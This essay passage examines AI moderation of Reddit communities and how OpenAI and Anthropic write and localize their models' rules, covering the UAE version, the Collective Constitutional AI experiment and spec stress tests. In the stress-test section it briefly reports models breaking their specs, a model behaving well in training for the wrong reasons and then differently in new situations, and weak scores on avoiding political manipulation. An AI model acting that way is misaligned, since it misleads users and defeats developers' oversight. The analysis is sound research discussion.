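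The comment arguably broke both rules, though, and removing it for disrespect would have done no harm. Some other errors may come from the data. Kachwala and colleagues matched moderators' decisions from 2005 to 2023 with the rules posted in November 2025, and some rules may have changed in between.

It is also unclear how far GPT-5.2 was from human performance. The moderators' own decisions were the answer key, and no other moderators took the test. An experienced moderator from another community might also do badly. Three of the researchers checked 100 labels and all three agreed on 85, but they were reading moderators' explanations of their decisions, which is much easier than judging the comments.

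### Adding past decisions to the rules

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used the same benchmark to test whether adding past decisions to written rules changes a model's accuracy. They gave a model, Jev, a community's rules, with or without the five comments from that community most similar to the one being judged and the decision on each. Jev returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. The table gives its percentage of correct answers.

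| | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Six large communities, all comments** | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| Violations | 37.1 | 62.3 |
| Other comments | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| ***PluRule* test set, all comments** | 48.4 | 53.6 |
| Violations | 35.3 | 43.9 |
| Other comments | 61.4 | 63.2 |

In the six large communities, past decisions made Jev much better at identifying which rule a comment had broken, but it still wrongly labeled almost a third of the other comments as violations. Jev may have learned more about which rules these moderators usually cite than about which comments they would remove.

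The gain was smaller on the full test set, partly because many communities had few past decisions to draw on. By the published counts, 1,128 of the 1,989 communities had none in the training data, and these communities accounted for about 40% of the test cases. A new community would also lack past decisions.

Past decisions don't help every model. Laya, another model of the same type, did slightly worse with them in the six large communities and only slightly better on the full test set. Past decisions also raised Jev's score from 29% to 52% on Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, which apply to the whole platform and so involve no local custom to learn. An improvement from past decisions is therefore weak evidence of a hidden local norm, because the examples may just make the written categories clearer.

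Swapping written rules may work better if the model has been trained to apply rules in general. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained models on past moderation decisions to match comments to rules on Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of forums. The models beat earlier systems and worked well on communities and rules that were new to them.

*GMP* (2026) describes a test in which the rules change. A model receives a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, with instructions to allow anything the list doesn't forbid. This is a good test of whether a model follows new rules, but a Reddit moderator with those instructions would leave up any content that violates only unwritten norms.

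### Telling a norm from uneven enforcement

Moderators who depart from the posted rules may be following an unwritten norm, but they may also be inconsistent, biased or tired. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that such problems may affect the decisions they used for training. A model that copies those decisions would copy the mistakes too.

Moderators also miss most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of comments in 97 popular communities broke a macro norm in 2016, and that moderators removed one in 20 of these. By 2020 they were removing one in ten. A model trained on this record could learn to treat most personal attacks as acceptable to the communities, when the moderators may never have seen them.

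Some of the 594 comments that stayed up may have been acceptable in their communities, since *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* notes that some communities openly permit vulgar or sexual comments. But such permission is unlikely to explain most of them.

Removals of comments about moderators are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticizing anyone. Of the 60 community models they tested, 16 predicted removal for all 50. In the real data, too, moderators in 34% of communities had removed more than 80% of the comments containing the word. If that figure comes from the balanced data, where half of all comments had been removed, 80% corresponds to an actual removal rate of about 17%, which is still more than three times the usual rate.

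These communities may have a norm against discussing moderation in public. Alternatively, most comments that mention moderators may be insults, or the moderators may be protecting themselves from criticism. The removals fit all three explanations, but only the first would justify an AI moderator in deleting a polite question about the rules.

Moderators' habits may not reflect the community's norms, because a social norm depends on the group's approval and removals show only what a few volunteers disapprove of. According to Reddit's policy, rules shape a community's culture explicitly, while votes and discussion shape it implicitly. *VASTU* (2026) uses votes to test whether models recognize what each community values, and concludes that they struggle to do so. Votes are also an imperfect measure of norms, because a popular comment can still break a rule that most members support.

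A better test, which none of these studies ran, would have several moderators from one community separately judge the same comments with the full discussion in view. If they disagreed, there would be no settled norm for a model to learn. If they agreed on decisions that the posted rules don't explain, they could try to write the missing rule and give it to moderators from elsewhere. If those outsiders still couldn't reproduce the decisions after the rule had been rewritten several times, the norm would probably be tacit.

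### Communities that copy each other's rules

Swapping rules would be more promising if communities that adopted the same written rules began to behave alike. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) used archived pages from 2,281 communities between 2011 and 2023 to trace how rules spread in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*. Larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule. Communities with similar topics often copied each other's basic rules, but communities that shared many users tended to adopt different ones.

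Moderators who work in several communities also carry rules from one to another. A community's odds of adopting a rule against off-topic posts were roughly twice as high if it shared a moderator with a community that already had one. For rules about harassment and advertising, sharing a moderator was associated with lower odds of adoption. Van Koevering and colleagues suggest that these rules need adjusting to each community and are harder to copy. Rules about enforcement changed most often, so moderators may find it easier to agree on what to forbid than on how to enforce it.

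Van Koevering and colleagues measured the texts of the rules but not the removals, so they can't show whether similar rules lead to similar behavior. Even if two communities with the same rules removed the same things, the reason might be that they share moderators. Researchers would need to compare communities that share a rule but no moderators. Kim and colleagues found differences in tolerance for personal attacks, which suggests that such communities would still often disagree about what to remove.

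Changing a community's written rules does seem to have some effect. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) found that users formed tighter clusters after communities added rules about structure, and interacted more after communities restricted what people could post. However, moderators often change rules because behavior is already changing, so it is hard to tell whether the new rules caused these effects.

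An AI moderator that relies on written rules may work best in new communities. Van Koevering and colleagues found that new communities increasingly start with a ready-made set of rules, whereas between 37% and 51% of those created in 2011 to 2013 started with hardly any. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit gave all newly created communities access in August 2026 to Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule.

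Reddit moderators can test a rule for its AI tool on old posts before switching it on, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). An established community can therefore find where its written rules differ from what its moderators actually remove, and rewrite them. But Reddit says the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. A new community has no old posts to test a rule on, but it also has few moderation habits that its written rules could fail to cover.

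## How AI companies adapt their models' written rules to countries

Governments want AI systems that suit their own laws, languages and customs, but few countries can build a leading model. OpenAI describes how it adapts its models for individual countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The company keeps one global rulebook, the Model Spec, and allows local versions to differ from it only in limited ways. A local version can answer in another language or a different tone, but it must give the same facts with the same balance.

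OpenAI's "red lines", which apply to every use of its models, prohibit using them for mass surveillance, persecution or weapons of mass destruction, or to erode people's participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI also commits to giving users easy access to trustworthy information that matters for their safety. If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds.

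OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of the rulebook in force at the time, separates tone from substance more exactly. Every rule has a published level of authority. Rules at the highest level, "root", apply regardless of what anyone writes in a conversation, while hints from the context are enough to override "guidelines", the lowest level. Except where the law requires more, a local version may override only guidelines. Rules on tone and style are mostly guidelines. Rules on honesty and objectivity are one level higher, so a user can override them with an explicit instruction, but a local version can't.

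The principle that no topic is off limits is only a guideline. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square, where an answer about the square's cultural significance that omits the 1989 massacre counts as a violation. Going by its level alone, a local version could drop this principle. But a local version cannot change the rule against lying, which also forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes.

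The exception for local law is a bigger gap. ChatGPT is honest about an omission if it tells readers that something is missing, but readers who see only one side of a dispute still have an unbalanced account of it.

### Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI's first example of localization is a pilot for students in Estonia. OpenAI (2025) announced in February 2025 that all secondary-school students and teachers there would get ChatGPT Edu, a version for education systems, starting with 10th and 11th graders. A year later it was testing a localized version that included the Estonian curriculum and local teaching methods. OpenAI (2026) reported that by May 2026 ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, but still described localizing the tools as part of the next phase.

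Researchers from the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how ChatGPT affects these students' learning. OpenAI has promised to share the findings but had not announced any by May. Even good results would be weak evidence that localization helps unless some students used the global version for comparison.

A curriculum is also easy to add, because it is already an authoritative text and most of it doesn't conflict with the Model Spec. History lessons would be harder to add. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940, while Russian officials have maintained that Estonia joined lawfully. If Russian schools wanted a version that taught their government's account as fact, OpenAI would have to refuse under its own policy, because the change would affect the substance of the model's answers.

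The United Arab Emirates may pose that kind of problem. On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI firm, on a version for the country's government. OpenAI would fine-tune it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might have content restrictions. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is thin evidence, because it comes from a single anonymous source and describes a hope rather than a contract term. Ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the country, with notices where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

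OpenAI made its commitment on the balance of facts for consumer products, where a chatbot that followed the monarchy's political line would break the rule. The 2025 *Model Spec* encourages organizations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, and developers who build on OpenAI's models, to follow the same principles but does not require them to. A version for officials might therefore lack the limits that protect an ordinary Emirati user, although the red lines on persecution and mass surveillance would still apply.

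OpenAI has expanded its work in the UAE since then, and the country was in the first group to join its education program. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a series of agreements in November, signed after the emirate's crown prince met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) says the partnership with Abu Dhabi began early in the year and should reduce some waits from days to minutes. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that the specialized ChatGPT is finished or said what rules it follows.

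The UAE project involves more than swapping written rules. Albergotti explains that OpenAI adapts a model for a local market by training it further, because building a new one would cost too much. Comparing the local and global rulebooks would not reveal everything that this training had changed.

### A polite refusal that is untrue

Suppose an Iranian has asked ChatGPT to handle everyday messages, and a neighbor offers a tray of homemade sweets. The user would love some and has nothing sweet in the house, but good manners call for a first reply such as "Please don't trouble yourself, we have plenty". The reply could count as tone because it is a way of being polite, but it is literally false, so it could also count as substance, which OpenAI does not let local versions change.

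The 2025 *Model Spec* supports both readings. Models should not mislead users or third parties, and OpenAI rules out even white lies meant to make someone feel better. But models may answer pleasantries like "How are you?" in natural ways. In a comment on an example about satire, OpenAI also writes that a statement isn't a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

The neighbor presumably has no such expectation and will offer again, so the reply is probably acceptable, but only because the neighbor knows the convention. The same words would mislead a neighbor who had just moved from Denmark, and the user would get no sweets. "We have plenty" is riskier than "Please don't trouble yourself" because even an Iranian might believe it. Applying the model's global rule on honesty therefore requires local knowledge of how a particular listener will understand a phrase.

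Local convention can also be part of the substance when ChatGPT translates. If a taxi driver tells a tourist that the ride is free, as the Iranian custom of taarof may require, a literal translation gives the right words but leaves the tourist with the false belief that they don't have to pay.

OpenAI's texts leave some room for ritual refusals. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company explains that a model should follow norms of politeness but avoid white lies that could amount to flattery and harm the user's interests. A ritual refusal neither flatters the user nor harms their interests. The user could also tell ChatGPT to decline the first offer, since an explicit instruction overrides the default on honesty. The difficulty arises only when a local version is expected to know the custom without being told.

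OpenAI rewrote the *Model Spec* in October 2026. It now has a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and most of the detailed guidance on style is gone. The new default favors the polite reply to the neighbor. But honesty and transparency are among the spec's five core values, so whether a model should give that reply still depends on whether it is honest.

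### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access models. This replaced a list of separate principles with a document that mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. A few firm rules remain for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic. For example, Claude must never help anyone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever arguments the person gives.

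The constitution has no separate rules for particular countries. The nearest thing is a passage on pluralism, which says that Claude should be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity" and, where feasible, act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept. Claude has to weigh this value, which doesn't settle what to write to the neighbor. Anthropic also bars white lies, but its honesty norms cover sincere assertions, and Claude could reasonably conclude that a ritual refusal isn't one.

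In the March article, OpenAI argues that explicit public rules let people tell whether a surprising answer is a bug or intended behavior, and give them something definite to criticize. The company accepts that a more capable model can work out more for itself, but argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no text to debate, and the model alone would decide what to refuse.

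These advantages matter particularly to a country adopting a foreign model. A ministry can read a list of local changes, object to one and later check whether the company removed it, which it can't easily do with a model's disposition to respect other cultures.

Anthropic concedes that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. It argues for judgment because rules fail in situations their drafters did not foresee, and because following a rule rigidly can teach a model something worse than the mistake itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about helping. Local customs create many unforeseen situations, as the taarof scenes with the boss's coffee and the employee's tea illustrate.

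A constitution that explains its reasons doesn't need to be rewritten for each country, much like the careful-and-competent standard in British traffic law. But someone still has to supply the local knowledge, and a model's judgment isn't culturally neutral. When Arif and colleagues didn't name a country, the models they tested tended to give advice that suited English-speaking countries. A model that relied on its judgment could make that mistake even while trying to respect everyone, and nobody could find the mistake by reading its constitution.

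The two companies' approaches overlap. Anthropic has its firm rules, and OpenAI wrote in March that explicit rules won't always capture everything important about a model's behavior. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the October rewrite, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment" when their instructions don't cover a situation.

That suggests the companies are converging, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast may have widened. He points out that OpenAI's text still consists of principles for action, while Anthropic's focuses on character, and that OpenAI cut passages about loving humanity and being curious. He also finds the red lines unchanged. Both views can be true, because OpenAI can ask its model for more judgment about what people want without asking it to develop a character of its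 own.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is little independent guidance on drafting model specs, and lists eight open problems.

### Training on principles from 1,000 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a company replaces its model's principles with someone else's. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The group was broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on each other's statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the statements.

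The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution. About half of its ideas were also in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers left out statements that divided the two main groups of voters, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that did roughly the reverse.

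They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the rest of the training the same. Both were trained with constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers using written principles, and training makes the answers it rates higher more likely. This experiment therefore swapped the rules in training, whereas NormAd swapped them in the prompt.

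The clearest change was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ, which asks questions about people from different groups. Many of the questions can't be answered from the text provided, and a biased model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories, which include age, religion and disability. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse.

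Other behavior hardly changed. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who compared their answers rated the two models about the same for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans, and found that the two models had similar political leanings.

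The new text changed some behavior without damaging the model's abilities, which is encouraging for rule swapping. But the unchanged political leanings are hard to interpret. The model may have learned them earlier, in a way that a few dozen principles couldn't shift. Or the new text may have contained nothing that would shift them, since the researchers had removed the statements that divided people. A national constitution drafted by consensus would also leave out such statements, so a model would handle the country's most disputed subjects much as it had before.

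The experiment also covered only one country. The members of the public and Anthropic's staff were mostly Americans with similar customs, and their two sets of principles had half of their ideas in common. The swap was therefore much smaller than replacing Anthropic's principles with those of, say, 1,000 Egyptians. In a better test of fit, the people who wrote the principles would judge both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

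### Different behavior under the same rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where models trained to follow the same written text behave differently. Such cases would show that the text alone doesn't determine behavior. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as social equity and business effectiveness. They paired values that could conflict and had language models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between them. One request was for help setting different prices in regions with different incomes, which might be good for business but unfair.

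Twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values, then measured how far apart the models' scores were. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

Most of this divergence is unsurprising, because the four companies have different rules. The more relevant comparison is among five OpenAI models that were all subject to the *Model Spec*. Where these models disagreed most, all five violated the text 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles in the text that contradicted each other or had several reasonable readings. For example, OpenAI tells models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, and a request can fall under both.

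Even the judges could not agree. Three language models from different companies assessed whether answers complied with the *Model Spec*, and their agreement came to about 0.42 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C),

where A is how often the judges agree and C is how often they would agree by chance. If C were 50%, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that two judges agreed 71% of the time. A government that negotiated a local rule with OpenAI could face the same difficulty in establishing whether a model had broken it.

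The researchers chose requests to provoke disagreement, so their figures don't show how often models diverge in ordinary use. The five OpenAI models also differed in size and training, which may explain some of the divergence instead of the wording. *SpecEval* (2025) is a broader audit, in which language models wrote test cases from the companies' rules and judged the answers of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution of the time in 84% of cases on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, one of the areas where a localized model would most need to be reliable.

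These are models from 2025. OpenAI reports in its March article that its newer models follow the *Model Spec* better, though a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against rules written later. The company says failures remain because training covers only some of the situations that arise, and because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

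Writers usually clarify an ambiguous text by adding examples. The *Model Spec* has many, most of which pair a good answer with a bad one. A local version would need its own examples, because a model won't learn how to treat the neighbor's sweets from an example of honest politeness written in San Francisco.

### Why arbitrary rules matter

OpenAI's plan depends on drafters being able to separate rules that must hold everywhere from rules that can vary. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) raises a difficulty for any such plan by arguing that a society's members can't easily tell its essential rules from its arbitrary ones, because both kinds feel the same to them. People raised with a rule about which foods are unclean may feel as strongly about it as they do about theft. Leibo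 and colleagues also doubt that enough discussion would lead everyone to agree on a single ethics. They would rather treat disagreement as permanent and let communities adapt AI systems to their own standards.

An outsider can't reliably sort the rules by asking what each one is for, because a rule with no direct purpose can still be useful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) calls a rule "silly" if breaking it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, as is often the case with a dress code. In the paper's mathematical model, such rules can help a group keep its important ones.

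People obey and defend important rules partly because they expect others to do so too, but they may seldom see those rules tested. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that a village enforces its rules or doesn't. In a village that does, bystanders object to 80% of violations, and in a lax one they object to 20%. (These numbers are invented.) Each time the newcomer sees someone object, the odds that the village enforces its rules rise by a factor of

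0.8/0.2 = 4.

After three objections the odds are 64 to 1. If the village forbids only theft and the newcomer witnesses one theft a year, reaching those odds takes three years. If someone breaks the dress code every week, it takes less than a month. Three violations that nobody objects to are equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion, and the newcomer can lock the door or leave before losing anything.

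In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, groups with silly rules coped better when members became less confident that others would enforce the rules. Members stayed if they found that the group did enforce them, and left sooner if it didn't. The silly rules have to be easy to follow, however, or the burden of following them outweighs the value of what members learn.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated foragers that could eat berries whose poison acted only after a delay, which made the danger hard to learn. In some groups, eating the poisonous berries was taboo, and foragers could earn a reward for punishing those that ate them. When a harmless berry was also taboo, the foragers had more chances to practice punishing and learned to enforce the taboo on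 poisonous berries sooner.

Both results come from simple models, and real customs may not work this way, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that a custom serves no purpose. If an assistant skips a greeting ritual because it adds no information, it will hardly matter in one conversation. But if it skipped the ritual in millions of messages a day, it could make it harder for people to see who still follows the local norms.

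The difficulty also applies to the global rules, since the people who write them are insiders too. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban white lies by default. Their drafters may see this as part of honesty itself, but many other people would see it as the custom of an unusually frank community, and might think it unkind to refuse to tell a harmless social lie. OpenAI's objectivity principle may be another example. OpenAI admits that the principle may be controversial because it lets a model stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong, but countries disagree about what else belongs on that list.

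### Limits that hold whatever local custom allows

Although it is uncertain whether many rules are universal or arbitrary, a ban on helping with genocide is clearly unlike a rule about who pours the tea. Wrongly leaving persecution to local custom is also a far worse mistake than wrongly treating an arbitrary rule as universal. The first may lead to deaths, while the second will make some users find a company's models stiff or rude, which the company can correct later. The same reasoning favors a short list of fixed limits, because each extra rule could impose a local habit on everyone.

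A fixed limit is also easier to justify when the people it protects have no say in local customs. The victims of a biological weapon may live in another country, and a persecuted minority lives under customs that others enforce. Leibo and colleagues' case for letting communities set their own standards is much weaker in such cases. Communities that disagree about nearly everything else could also adopt these limits as a settlement, without agreeing on why the limits are right.

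OpenAI negotiates with governments, whose requests may not reflect local custom. If the UAE's government wants a chatbot to follow its political line, Emiratis may not share that preference, and they might be unable to say so. Moderators' decisions on Reddit were an uncertain guide to what their communities valued, and a government's requests are probably a worse guide where criticizing the government is risky. A company could check whether residents agree by surveying them anonymously, as Anthropic did with Americans, though in some countries people wouldn't trust the survey.

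The hardest cases fall between the fixed limits and matters of tone. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell a user who asked about gay rights that the request violates local law. Suppose a gay man there asks how to avoid HIV, and the law covers that as well. OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy information that is critical for safety, and also promises to respect local laws, but it does not explain in its policy which promise takes priority. A model relying on judgment might give him the medical facts, but neither he nor his government could be sure of this beforehand.
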